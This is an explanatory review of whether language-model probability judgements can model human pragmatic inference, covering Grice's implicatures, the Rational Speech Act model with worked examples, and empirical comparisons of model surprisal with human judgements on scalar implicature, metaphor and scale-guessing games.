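# Can language models' probability judgements serve as cognitive models of human pragmatic reasoning?

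## Pragmatic inference, the Rational Speech Act model and language model probabilities

Pragmatic inference is how listeners work out what a speaker meant from the literal meaning of a sentence, its context, and what they think the speaker could have said instead. Philosophers and linguists have studied it since the 1960s, and since about 2012 cognitive scientists have had models that predict the probability that people will interpret a word in a certain way or choose a certain word. Language models, the neural networks that predict text, also give probabilities for such cases, although nobody designed them as theories of conversation. Researchers disagree about whether those probabilities can substitute for people's answers, form one part of a theory about people, or explain how people arrive at their answers.

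### What speakers leave unsaid

Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies that she has to work. Alan infers that she will miss the party, although she has not said so and her sentence does not mean that. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature*, which also shows that the inference depends on the question. If Alan had asked what Barb was doing that day, he would have learned from the same reply only that she was going to work. Barb could also have blocked the inference by adding that she might be able to leave early.

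The philosopher H. P. Grice called such unsaid meanings "implicatures". In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he traced them to a general expectation that people cooperate when they talk, which he named the Cooperative Principle. He divided its maxims under four headings: be as informative as the exchange requires and no more (Quantity), say only what you believe and have evidence for (Quality), be relevant (Relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (Manner). Grice thought of these as ordinary good sense about joint activity. For example, someone helping to mend a car who hears that the job needs four screws should hand over four, not two or six.

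The most studied case is the word "some". When a speaker says "Some athletes smoke", listeners usually conclude that not all athletes do. The speaker could have said "all", which is just as short and more informative. A cooperative speaker who knew that all athletes smoked would have said "all", so presumably not all of them do. Linguists call this inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one a scalar implicature. It is not part of the meaning of "some", since a speaker can add "indeed, all do" without contradiction.

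The argument assumes that the speaker knows whether the stronger statement is true. If someone asks Gina whether all athletes smoke and she answers that some do, a listener would naturally conclude that she doesn't know about the rest. Listeners also seem to consider how well the speaker knows the language. *A model of rational interlocutors* (Wu and Cai, 2026) reviews experiments by Fairchild and Papafragou in which people rated underinformative sentences, such as "some people have noses with two nostrils", as more sensible when a short biography presented the writer as a non-native speaker of English.

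Grice's account has a well-known problem with the choice of alternatives. "Several athletes smoke" is also stronger than "Some athletes smoke", so the same argument, with "several" in place of "all", would show that it is false that several athletes smoke. Nobody draws that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the choice between alternatives as an unsolved problem for pragmatic theory. The account is also difficult to use in experiments. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, a 2016 review by Goodman and Frank, points out that participants' answers come in degrees, while an informal theory of maxims predicts at most the direction of an effect.

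### The Rational Speech Act model

Their own remedy is the Rational Speech Act (RSA) model, which expresses Grice's picture as three equations. They describe a listener who reasons about a speaker, who reasons about a much simpler listener. Here, $u$ is an utterance, $s$ is a state of the world (in the example below, the object the speaker has in mind), $P(s)$ is the prior probability of $s$, and $T(u,s)$ is the truth value of the utterance, which is 1 if $u$ is true of $s$ and 0 if it is false.

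The simplest figure, the literal listener, rules out the states in which the utterance is false and otherwise keeps the prior beliefs:

$$L_0(s \mid u) \propto T(u,s)\, P(s)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to": one divides by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The pragmatic speaker prefers utterances that would lead the literal listener to the right state, and avoids costly ones:

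$$S_1(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\,[\log L_0(s \mid u) - C(u)]\big)$$

Here $C(u)$ is the cost of the utterance, for instance its length, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the speaker favours the best option. When the cost is zero, the rule simplifies to $S_1(u \mid s) \propto L_0(s \mid u)^{\alpha}$. The speaker almost always picks the most informative word when $\alpha$ is large, and picks almost at random among the true words when $\alpha$ is near zero.

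The pragmatic listener then applies Bayes' rule, working back from the utterance to the state that would best explain why the speaker chose it:

$$L_1(s \mid u) \propto S_1(u \mid s)\, P(s)$$

*Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi, 2024) gives the speaker's rule without $\alpha$ in the exponent. Taken literally, this fixes $\alpha$ at 1, but the paper later varies it, so the omission looks like a slip. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) gives the full form and shows how it corresponds to Grice's maxims. The speaker never says anything false (Quality), and favours utterances that are true of fewer states (Quantity) and take less effort to produce (Manner). The basic model has no counterpart to Relation, but extended versions add a topic of conversation and reward only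 information relevant to it.

The equations can be applied to a reference game, an experiment in which a speaker picks a word for one of several visible objects or a listener picks the object that a word refers to. In this example, the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker must use exactly one of the words "blue", "green", "square" and "circle". All objects are equally likely beforehand, every word has zero cost, and $\alpha = 1$.

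The calculation starts with the literal listener. "Circle" is true only of the blue circle and "green" only of the green square, so the listener picks those objects with probability 1. "Blue" and "square" are each true of two objects, so the listener picks each of the two with probability 1/2.

Now the speaker. To describe the blue circle, "circle" scores 1 and "blue" scores 1/2, while the other two words are false and score 0. Dividing by the total of 3/2 gives 2/3 for "circle" and 1/3 for "blue". For the blue square, "blue" and "square" both score 1/2, so the speaker is indifferent. The full set of choices is:

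| Object to describe | "blue" | "square" | "circle" | "green" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Green square | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The pragmatic listener who hears "blue" uses the first column, which gives 1/2 for the blue square, 1/3 for the blue circle and 0 for the green square. These sum to 5/6, so the blue square gets (1/2)/(5/6) = 3/5 and the blue circle 2/5. The literal meaning fits both blue objects equally well, but the listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle". Experimenters call the blue square the target here, the blue circle the competitor (literally true but less apt) and the green square the distractor (false).

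Three-fifths is a mild preference, and $\alpha$ controls its strength. In this game the listener's probability for the blue square is $(1+2^{\alpha})/(3+2^{\alpha})$, which is 5/7 at $\alpha = 2$ and 17/19, or about 89%, at $\alpha = 4$. Prior expectations can also overturn the preference. At $\alpha = 1$, a listener who thinks the blue circle is more than one and a half times as likely a topic as the blue square will favour the circle, even after making the pragmatic inference.

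The same calculation gives the inference from "some" to "not all". In a simple example, there are two possible states, one where all athletes smoke and one where only some do, and two utterances, "some" and "all". In the second state only "some" is true, so the speaker says it with probability 1. In the first, both are true but "all" is twice as informative, so the speaker says "some" with probability 1/3. A listener who hears "some" weighs 1 against 1/3 and gives "not all" a probability of 3/4.

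But the implicature vanishes if the model includes a third utterance, "some but not all", at no cost. The speaker in the second state then has a better option and also says plain "some" only a third of the time, so hearing "some" no longer favours either state. Giving the longer phrase a cost restores the implicature, so the prediction depends on which alternatives the modeller lists and what costs they assign. Grice's problem with "several" therefore remains, but the modeller's assumptions are at least explicit.

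Frank and Goodman introduced RSA in this form in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), where they asked people to bet on which word a speaker would use or which object a listener should pick. To measure the prior, they had a separate group bet on the object after hearing that the speaker had used an unknown word. The average bets correlated with the model's predictions at 0.98 for speakers and 0.99 for listeners. Some of that agreement comes from easy cases, in which a word is plainly false or fits only one object. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation for listeners drops to 0.87. It is also unclear how many layers of mutual reasoning people use. In the experiments that Goodman and Frank review, people mostly performed at chance when a puzzle needed more than the three layers above, though one later study found signs of deeper reasoning in about 15% of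 participants. Franke and colleagues have since run a text-only version of the blue-square game with 302 people to compare their choices with a language model's.

### How a language model assigns a probability

A language model reads a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. The network first computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total:

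$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the probabilities that training produced. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the three tokens of "some of them" have probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the string has probability 0.04. These products quickly become tiny, so researchers use the string's log-probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. In this example it is about −3.2, using natural logarithms. Surprisal is the log-probability with the sign reversed, 3.2, so less expected strings have higher surprisal. Adding a token can never raise the log-probability, so long strings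 tend to score lower than short ones, which complicates experiments that compare answers of different lengths.

To predict choices, researchers apply a second softmax to the scores of the candidate answers instead of single tokens. Suppose a model gives two answers log-probabilities of −2 and −3. Multiplying both by a parameter $\alpha$ before the softmax gives the first answer 73% at $\alpha = 1$, 88% at $\alpha = 2$ and 62% at $\alpha = 0.5$. The RSA speaker chooses utterances by the same rule, and $\alpha$ is the inverse of a temperature. The resemblance is purely formal, because the quantity that $\alpha$ multiplies in RSA measures how much an utterance would help a listener, whereas in a language model it measures how expected the string is, for whatever reason.

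A string can have a low probability for several reasons. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) separate two influences on probability: how likely anyone is to express the message at all, and whether the string expresses it grammatically. The language model GPT-2 assigns a lower probability to the correct "The moons emerge" than to the incorrect "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely talk about several moons. Hu and colleagues therefore defend comparing minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in one respect and convey the same message. They study grammar, but the same problem arises in pragmatics, where a low probability for an apt answer might reflect a rare word or an odd topic.

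A language model's probabilities also depend on how it was trained. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so its probabilities estimate how such text tends to continue. A post-trained model, such as the chat assistants most people use, is then trained further with rewards for helpful, correct or well-rated answers, so its probabilities describe what such an assistant would write next. These probabilities may therefore be better for identifying a sensible answer but worse for estimating how often people give each answer.

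### From a model's number to a person's behaviour

To compare a network's surprisal for a string with a person's reading time, a researcher needs a linking hypothesis, an assumption that connects a model's output to a measured human behaviour. The linking hypothesis with the best record holds that the time a reader spends on a word grows in proportion to the word's surprisal.

This claim is one of two competing views. One is that readers prepare for likely words in advance, so reading gets faster in proportion to a word's probability, and small differences among unlikely words hardly matter. The other is that readers keep revising their guesses about what the sentence means, and the effort of revision equals the surprisal. On this second view, going from a probability of 0.0001 to 0.0099 should save a reader as much time as going from 0.01 to 0.99, since both are 99-fold increases. *An Existence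 Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) uses these figures to explain why researchers turned to language models. The traditional method, the cloze task, asks people to fill in the next word, and no affordable number of participants can distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a hundred.

Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, tested the rival views on six English datasets with more than 2.2 million data points. They used a flexible statistical model to estimate the shape of the curve and found that reading time was roughly linear in surprisal. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) notes that surprisal also predicts reading times in eleven languages, but that other quantities inside a network do too. Representations in a network's early layers predict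 reading times for the eyes' first pass over a word better than surprisal does.

Even if the link is sound, a given language model may not match people well. Shain and colleagues found that the small version of GPT-2 predicted reading times substantially better than GPT-3, which has over a thousand times as many parameters and predicts text much better. Liu and Mei (2026), in *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading*, found the same reversal when they compared GPT-2 small with larger GPT-2 and Llama models. They attribute it partly to overconfidence and partly to memorised wording that a human reader would still read slowly. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) raises the related worry that these probabilities may draw on a memory far beyond any person's. It seems, then, that at least past a certain size, a model that predicts text better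 does not necessarily predict reading times better.

A stricter test of the link, described in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026), estimates from ordinary sentences how much each unit of surprisal slows reading, then uses that rate to predict the slowdown on garden-path sentences such as "The horse raced past the barn fell", which lead readers into a wrong analysis. If surprisal fully explained reading difficulty, the same rate should hold for both kinds of sentence. According to *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, neural language models of many sizes and designs have failed to capture the garden-path effect, although the paper's title indicates that such a model can do so. These failures could come from the theory of reading, the link, or only the language model's estimate of what people expect.

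In pragmatics, too, the human data depend on how experimenters interpret people's answers. Experimenters often show people an underinformative sentence and count the answer "wrong" as a sign that the reader drew the implicature. In *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019) had participants judge guesses about cards, for instance "There is a cat on the card" when the card showed a cat and a dog. With the options "wrong", "neither" and "right", 8% answered "wrong" and 12% "neither". Counting only "wrong" gives an implicature rate of 8%, and counting everything short of "right" gives 20%. With two options the rate was 14%. Whether a language model matches the human rate of an inference can therefore depend on which rate is used and what the answers are assumed to mean.

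### Three roles for a language model

In its most modest role, a language model is a proxy that predicts human answers, with no claim about how people arrive at them. Franke and colleagues describe many practical uses of language models as cheap stand-ins for average human judgement. A proxy should be tested against the full distribution of human responses. If 60% of people pick the blue square, a model that picks it every time has the "correct" answer but is still a poor proxy. Some psycholinguists use the word "proxy" more ambitiously. *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics* (2026) describes a "cognitive view" in which a language model is a proxy for the probabilities in a person's mind, as opposed to the frequencies in a body of text. A proxy in the modest sense need not reflect either.

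A language model can also be one component of a cognitive model, meaning an account of how people arrive at their answers. The cognitive model's explicit steps then provide the explanation, and the language model supplies inputs to those steps. The trouble with "some but not all" shows why this is attractive, since RSA needs a list of alternatives and modellers have mostly written that list by hand. Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke (2026), in *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning*, have language models propose and judge the alternatives, while hand-written rules carry out the reasoning. Computer scientists call such hybrids neuro-symbolic models. A hybrid can produce good overall results even when one part is bad, so each part needs to be checked separately against human data.

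The boldest proposal is to use the language model itself as a cognitive model. In *Cognitive modeling using artificial intelligence* (2025), Frank and Goodman argue that AI models can serve this purpose if researchers train them on human-scale amounts of input and test them with careful experiments. Large commercial models do not meet the first condition, because they learn from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

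The blue-square game shows how the three roles differ. Suppose a language model is given a description of the three objects and the speaker's word, "blue", and assigns the blue square a probability of 0.6. RSA predicts exactly this, and if people also choose the blue square 60% of the time, the language model is an excellent proxy for them on this item. The number could also be an ingredient in a larger explicit model. But the network might have reached 0.6 by something like weighing what the speaker would have said about the circle, by drawing on many such puzzles in its training text, or by favouring the blue square because it came first in the list. Only in the first case would it have much claim to explain what people do. The question is which of the three roles language models' probability judgements can fill for human pragmatic reasoning, and for which kinds of inference.

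## The case that model probabilities track human pragmatic judgements

The way people write gives us reason to expect language models' probabilities to track human pragmatic judgements. People mostly write to inform their readers and choose their words accordingly. For example, writers who know that all athletes smoke will usually write "all", so those who write "some" tend to continue differently, perhaps by turning to the athletes who don't smoke. A network has to learn these regularities to predict text well, and listeners rely on the same regularities. Its probabilities should therefore reflect the expectations behind pragmatic inference, even though nobody taught it Grice's maxims.

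The RSA equations make the argument exact. Suppose that every text came from RSA speakers, and that a perfect predictor has just read the utterance $u$, "Some athletes smoke". It must then give a continuation $c$ the probability

$$P(c \mid u) = \sum_s P(c \mid u, s)\, L_1(s \mid u)$$

The sum covers the states the writer might have in mind, weighted by the pragmatic listener's probabilities, $L_1(s \mid u)$. In the earlier two-state example, that listener gave "not all" a probability of 3/4. Suppose writers who know that only some athletes smoke continue with "The others" 40% of the time, and writers who know that all of them smoke never do. The perfect predictor then gives "The others" a probability of 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3. A network that used only the literal meaning of "some" would treat the two states as equally likely and give 0.2. It would predict the text worse, so training would push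 its estimate towards 0.3, which includes the implicature.

Real writers are not RSA speakers, no network predicts perfectly, and a transcript omits much of what the people in a conversation could see. The argument also concerns only the probabilities, not how a network computes them. A network might reach 0.3 by learning which phrases follow "some", with nothing inside it that corresponds to a writer choosing words.

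People may do something similar, though. *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning* (White, Mu and Goodman, 2020) explores the idea that speakers learn to amortise the RSA computation. They do the demanding reasoning while learning, and can later choose good words without repeating it. The neural speakers in the paper's simulations learned by trying to communicate successfully with an internal model of a listener. If human listeners learn in a comparable way, their quick understanding of "some" may also be largely a trained response.

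### Expecting the word the speaker left out

Listeners draw scalar implicatures far more often for some word pairs than for others. Linguists call this variation scalar diversity. Ronai and Xiang (2022) describe the first large study of it, in which van Tiel and colleagues tested 43 pairs and found rates from 4% for seven pairs to 100% for two. People who hear that success is possible usually infer that it is not certain, but few who hear that a painting is ugly infer that it is not hideous. The rate also varies within a single pair, such as "some" and "all". "I like some country music" strongly suggests "not all", while a remark about helping people "to appreciate some of the things that we have here" hardly does.

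Hu, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Expectations over Unspoken Alternatives Predict Pragmatic Inferences*, proposed one explanation for both kinds of variation. A listener who hears "This student is intelligent" can conclude that the student is not brilliant only if the speaker would have said "brilliant" had it been true. The more listeners expect the stronger word as an alternative, the more informative its absence is, and the more often they should draw the inference.

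How strongly listeners expect the stronger alternative is hard to measure, because the speaker doesn't say it. Hu and colleagues approached this as a word prediction problem. They rewrote each sentence to state the implicature, as in "The elephant is big, but not enormous", and measured the surprisal of the stronger word. In the frame "X, but not Y", Y is usually a stronger word related to X, so low surprisal means that the network strongly associates the two words as a contrasting pair. They predicted that the higher the surprisal, the fewer people would draw the inference.

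The human data on variation within a single pair came from 1,363 sentences with "some" in recorded telephone conversations. Judith Degen, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier asked 243 people to rate how similar each sentence was to a version with "some, but not all", on a scale from 1 to 7. A high rating means that adding the implicature changes little, so the reader had probably drawn it already. Surprisal for "all" in BERT, a network that fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it, correlated with the ratings at −0.40. This is a real but moderate relationship, accounting for about 16% of the variation.

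The second measure allows for the possibility that listeners have a meaning in mind and no particular word. Someone who hears "big" may think of the idea "very big", which "huge", "massive" and "enormous" express about equally well. An experimenter who then asks about "enormous" will get the inference even if the listener would have expected "huge". To capture this, Hu and colleagues took a set $\mathcal{A}$ of possible alternatives and averaged their probabilities, weighting each one by its similarity to the stronger word that the experiment had tested:

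$$-\log\left(\frac{\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}P(a)\cdot \mathrm{sim}(a,\text{strong})}{\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \mathrm{sim}(a,\text{strong})}\right)$$

The similarities came from GloVe, an older method that represents words as vectors based on which words occur near them. In an invented example, a network gives "enormous" a probability of 0.01, "huge" 0.20 and "red" 0.01, and their similarities to "enormous" are 1, 0.8 and 0.2. The surprisal of "enormous" alone is 4.6. The weighted average probability is 0.172/2 = 0.086, so the meaning-based surprisal is 2.5.

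For "some", where grammar allows few alternatives, the set held eight words, including "most", "many" and "all". The meaning-based measure, at −0.43, did slightly better than the surprisal of "all". Hu and colleagues then put both measures into one regression with six sentence features that Degen had already found to matter, such as whether "of the" follows "some". Only the meaning-based measure still improved the prediction.

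The difference was much larger across word pairs. This test used GPT-2, 148 pairs of adjectives, adverbs and verbs from four human studies, and up to 1,000 candidate words for each part of speech. In each study, people read a short statement such as "This student is intelligent" and answered yes or no when asked whether the speaker would deny the stronger word. The surprisal of the tested word predicted the inference rate in only one of the four datasets, Ronai and Xiang's, with a correlation of −0.36. The meaning-based measure predicted it in three, with correlations of −0.40, −0.34 and −0.42. In the fourth, from van Tiel and colleagues, the correlation was −0.17, which is not significantly different from zero. That study had the fewest participants (28) and only ten ratings per item, which may explain the weak correlation.

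The individual cases fit this pattern. After "big, but not", GPT-2 gives "huge" the highest probability, while the experiment had tested "enormous". Hu and colleagues conclude that people reason about alternatives as concepts. But part of the gain could arise because the surprisal of a single word also reflects how rare that word is, and averaging over related words removes some of that noise.

Hu and colleagues also tested their underlying assumption that GPT-2's expectations resemble people's. Ronai and Xiang had asked people to complete a short dialogue and counted how often they produced the stronger word. GPT-2's surprisal correlated with those counts at −0.36. Hu and colleagues took this as support for using the network as a stand-in, but the two measures share about 13% of their variation. GPT-2 is therefore a rough stand-in, and it is somewhat surprising that the method worked as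 well as it did.

Hu and colleagues use GPT-2 only to estimate human expectations, from which a linguistic theory predicts how often people will draw the inference. They did not test whether GPT-2 itself understands "some" as "not all". They divide a scalar implicature into two steps, finding the alternatives and ruling them out, and say that their results mainly concern the first. For the second step they point to RSA. The two steps could be combined by modelling a listener who is uncertain which alternatives the speaker considered and averages the RSA prediction over the possible sets.

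The yes-or-no questions in these experiments can also elicit inferences other than implicatures. Told that a movie started at 2:30, most people would agree that it did not finish at 2:30 because they know movies take time, not because they considered what else the speaker could have said. Their answer would still look like an implicature from "start" to "not finish", and a network trained on text might match it through world knowledge.

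BERT and GPT-2 were already old in 2023, and later work on scalar diversity has turned to larger models. This work tests the models themselves, whereas Hu and colleagues used models to study human judgements. *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics* examined what GPT-4 and other models know about scalar adjectives and whether that knowledge extends to scalar diversity. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that tests confined to "some" and "all" may overestimate a model's competence, so it uses many pairs of scalar terms. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) warns that efforts to make models more pragmatic could make them draw every implicature equally strongly, which people do not do.

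Reading research offers a more recent example of the instrumental use. The word "again" triggers the presupposition that something has happened before, and readers slow down when the context does not support this. *When Context Misleads* (2026) compared human eye movements in such passages with the surprisal of the critical word after the trigger. Surprisal from the Dutch model GEITje predicted all three measures of how long readers looked in the first of two studies, and the small model GPT-Neo-125M gave very similar results. Larger GPT models generally gave lower surprisal values. The approach therefore extends beyond scalar words, with the same link between surprisal and reading time that Shain and colleagues established for ordinary text.

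### An inference hidden behind a correct answer

Hu and colleagues urged others to ask whether models are sensitive to what makes human inferences stronger or weaker. Rakshit, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Suite of LMs Comprehend Puzzle Statements*, using material from Dentella and colleagues (2024), who had reported that language models lag behind people at questions like this one: "Cleo and Alice were kissed by Mary. In this context, was Mary kissed?" The expected answer is no, because the text doesn't mention anyone kissing Mary. But kissing is usually mutual, as are hugging and greeting, so a reader may well suppose that someone kissed her back. 40% of the puzzles were about actions of this kind.

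Rakshit and colleagues gave the puzzles to 120 new participants. Those who could look back at the statements while answering gave the expected answer 85.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for those who saw the question only after the statements had disappeared. Both groups, like the participants in the original study, made more errors on the mutual actions. Bard and Gemini, the language models with the lowest scores in that study, also made more errors on these.

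They then looked at the probabilities of Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model that had done worse than people when it answered in words. After each puzzle, they compared the log-probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The expected answer had the higher log-probability on every item, but the gap was significantly smaller when the question concerned a mutual action. The smaller gap reflects the inference that misleads people. The model's written answers had shown neither this effect nor consistent accuracy. Researchers dispute how far such probabilities should be trusted over a model's written answers.

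This is good evidence that one factor pushes people and the network in the same direction, but it doesn't show how closely the network's confidence follows human error rates from puzzle to puzzle. A system that always ranks the expected answer first is better than people at the puzzle, so its top answers are a poor guide to what people will say. Rakshit and colleagues repeated the test in December 2025 with the reasoning models o1-mini and GPT-5, and both gave the expected answer every time, which makes their answers a worse proxy for human readers than those of earlier models. Llama's probabilities may also reflect only the knowledge that kisses are usually mutual, as with the movie that started at 2:30.

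### Where "strong" begins

Many pragmatic inferences are about degree. How much strength "Jack is strong" implies, for example, depends on who Jack is. On a common analysis, the sentence is true if Jack's strength exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and listeners infer a plausible $\theta$ from the context. RSA models can derive a probability for each value of $\theta$, but the calculation soon becomes unmanageable for phrases such as "somewhat strong". Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, tested whether a language model could supply these probabilities in a single step, having already learned the inference in training.

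Lipkin and colleagues gave code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code, a prompt that described a tug-of-war game as a short computer program, followed by a sentence about Jack. In the program, players' strength followed a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. They measured the probability the model assigned to each of eleven translations of the sentence into code, which differed only in the threshold, from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They then used a softmax to turn the eleven log-probabilities into a distribution. Sixty people, 30 in each of two experiments, set a slider to the threshold they thought each sentence implied.

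The model's distribution matched the human one for every sentence that described Jack's strength without a negation. "Jack is very strong" shifted both to higher values than "Jack is strong". In the second experiment, the program also defined leagues of beginners, intermediates and professionals, with mean strengths of 30, 50 and 70. The two distributions matched for 17 of 18 sentences, including some that referred to the league only indirectly, such as by calling Jack very strong for someone new to the game. To interpret that description, the network had to connect "new to the game" with the beginners and then place "very strong" within their range.

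The model matched human judgements poorly on negation and related constructions. It matched on only half of the sentences with a negation such as "not weak". When Lipkin and colleagues reversed the task, asking below what strength Jack counts as weak or not strong, the model matched only on the control sentence, "Jack has at most average strength". On the others, it tended to set the threshold too high.

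Two features of the method make the successes look better than they are. Two distributions counted as a match if they were closer than they would have been after randomly reshuffling their values across thresholds, and a smooth hump in roughly the right place will usually pass this test. The softmax parameter $\alpha$ for each sentence was also fitted to human data on the other sentences, so the width of the model's distribution depends partly on human data, though the location of its peak does not. The human distributions also show how much people differ from one another, and a single listener's uncertainty could be larger or smaller.

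Lipkin and colleagues compared whole distributions for each sentence, so their study supports more than a correlation between averages. They reasoned that a perfect match could have meant either that the network performs the inference implicitly or that regularities in its training text are enough to reproduce the result without any computation over a model of the situation. They thought their data at least partly supported the second explanation. On that view, people may also retrieve some pragmatic inferences and compute others afresh, and negation may be a case where they have to compute. The idea is attractive, but one game and one adjective are limited evidence for it, and newer models have long since surpassed code-davinci-002.

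### Metaphor and agreement with a theory

The evidence on metaphor is different because the comparison was with RSA. If someone says "John is a shark", RSA's literal listener believes that John is a fish with fins. The speaker wants to convey only one feature, perhaps how aggressive John is, and accepts that the rest will be false. The pragmatic listener infers which feature the speaker most likely wanted to convey, and concludes that John is an aggressive human.

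Carenini, Bodot and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Behave (Almost) as Rational Speech Actors*, reported that a Rational Speech Act (RSA) model predicts GPT2-XL's handling of metaphors well. In their summary on the conference's page, they make the stronger claim that GPT models embody reasoning mechanisms resembling RSA. A good fit between the two systems' outputs does not establish this, because many procedures could favour "aggressive" as the meaning of a shark metaphor, including simple association between the two words.

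The relevance of this result to people depends on how well the RSA model predicts human interpretations. Carenini, Schaeken and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Fully Interpretable and More Scalable RSA Model for Metaphor Understanding*, measured this for 24 Italian metaphors. They had 58 people list features of the nouns, 37 rate how typical each feature was, and 40 choose the best interpretation of each metaphor from 59 features. The average correlation between the model's probabilities and people's choices was 0.64. It was 0.80 for metaphors whose intended feature belongs to the ordinary concept, as elegance does to swans in "Dancers are swans", and 0.48 for the other metaphors. For "Philosophers are airplanes", people most often chose creativity, while the RSA model ranked size first.

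The two findings do not show how closely GPT2-XL matches people. If GPT2-XL correlated with the RSA model at 0.8, and the RSA model with people at 0.64, the correlation between GPT2-XL and people could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.97. Carenini and colleagues call the GPT evidence preliminary, and suggest only that RSA mechanisms "might be embedded" in language models.

A comparison with RSA in a reference game gave weaker support. In *Are LLMs good pragmatic speakers?*, Jian and Siddharth (2024) scored candidate descriptions of objects with both RSA and Llama3-8B-Instruct, and found that the two sets of scores correlated positively but did not agree closely. In her thesis on how people process metaphor, Mangiaterra even treats language-model surprisal and an RSA-inspired measure as representing two different theories of what brain responses to metaphors reflect.

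A team including Suozzi and Lebani has since made the direct comparison with people, using language models trained on Italian text. They compared the log-likelihoods the models gave to people's own interpretations of metaphors with those they gave to implausible interpretations. The models partly reproduced human understanding, and the results varied with how conventional the metaphor was and with its context.

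### Guessing a point on a scale

*On the Same Wavelength?* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest of these comparisons and tests much newer models. It uses a party game called Wavelength, in which two players share a scale between opposites such as hot (0) and cold (100). One player knows a target number and gives a short clue, and the other guesses the number. For a target of 70 on the hot–cold scale, a speaker offered "early winter", and listeners guessed 76.3 on average. Qiu and colleagues chose 50 pairs of opposites with two targets each and recruited 708 people to write clues and make guesses. For each target, they kept the clue that worked best, along with 40 guesses for it.

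They then had language models play the listener, including several sizes of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, as well as DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. When they could see a model's probabilities, they asked for a guess and read off the probability of each multiple of five. For the other models, they sampled 32 answers. Larger models did better, and the largest came close to human accuracy. The best model in each family generally had a correlation above 0.9 with the average human guess.

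That is the highest figure in this literature, but world knowledge probably explains much of the agreement. The targets span the whole scale, so a system that knows only that sprinting is physical and chess is mental will get most of the correlation. Qiu and colleagues also kept only the clues that worked best for people, and good clues leave less to infer. The range of concepts is still impressive, extending far beyond tug-of-war.

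The agreement also holds only for averages. If half of all people guess 60 and the other half guess 80, a model that always outputs 70 matches the average but nobody's actual guess. Qiu and colleagues consistently found a similar pattern, in which human guesses varied more and the models concentrated their probability on a few values. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering generally brought their distributions closer to the human ones, but a significant gap remained.

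Qiu and colleagues next built an RSA listener around each language model, using the network's guesses as the literal listener and its proposals as the alternative clues a speaker might have given. This barely improved accuracy, and changing the alternatives made little difference. One reason is that a confident guess is hard to overturn. The RSA listener lowers a number's probability when other clues would have conveyed it well. If a network puts 98% of its probability on 70 and 1% on 65, the clues taken together would have to point to 70 about 98 times as strongly as to 65 just to make the two equal. The networks' guesses may also already reflect what the speaker could have said, which would support the optimistic view. When the networks reasoned step by step, their written reasoning often included alternative clues.

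The results were different when the models had to give the clue. The network proposed 32 candidate clues for each target. The RSA speaker then weighted each clue by how likely the network was to produce it and how likely a listener, simulated by the same network, was to recover the target from it. For a target of 60 on a scale from short to long, Qwen3 32B alone gave the clue "jeans", and people guessed 84.4. With the RSA step it gave "novella", and they guessed 49.0. When a person gave the clue "Hollywood movie", they guessed 59. The following table shows the average distance between guess and target for clues from Qwen3 32B and from people, where lower is better.

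| Who guessed | Qwen3, direct | Direct with RSA | Step by step | Step by step with RSA | Human clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 15.48 | 11.92 | 14.23 | 11.61 | 8.98 |
| Llama3 70B | 15.18 | 9.87 | 12.74 | 8.62 | 8.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 14.39 | 7.66 | 12.25 | 6.79 | 9.85 |

With human listeners, the RSA step closes about half of the gap between Qwen3's clues and human clues. When Qwen3 does the guessing, its RSA clues appear to beat human clues by a wide margin, largely because the RSA step picks clues that lead Qwen3 itself to the right guess. The human clues also had an advantage, since they were the best of several. Even so, a network that predicts average human guesses very well was clearly worse than people at choosing words that would lead a person to the right guess.

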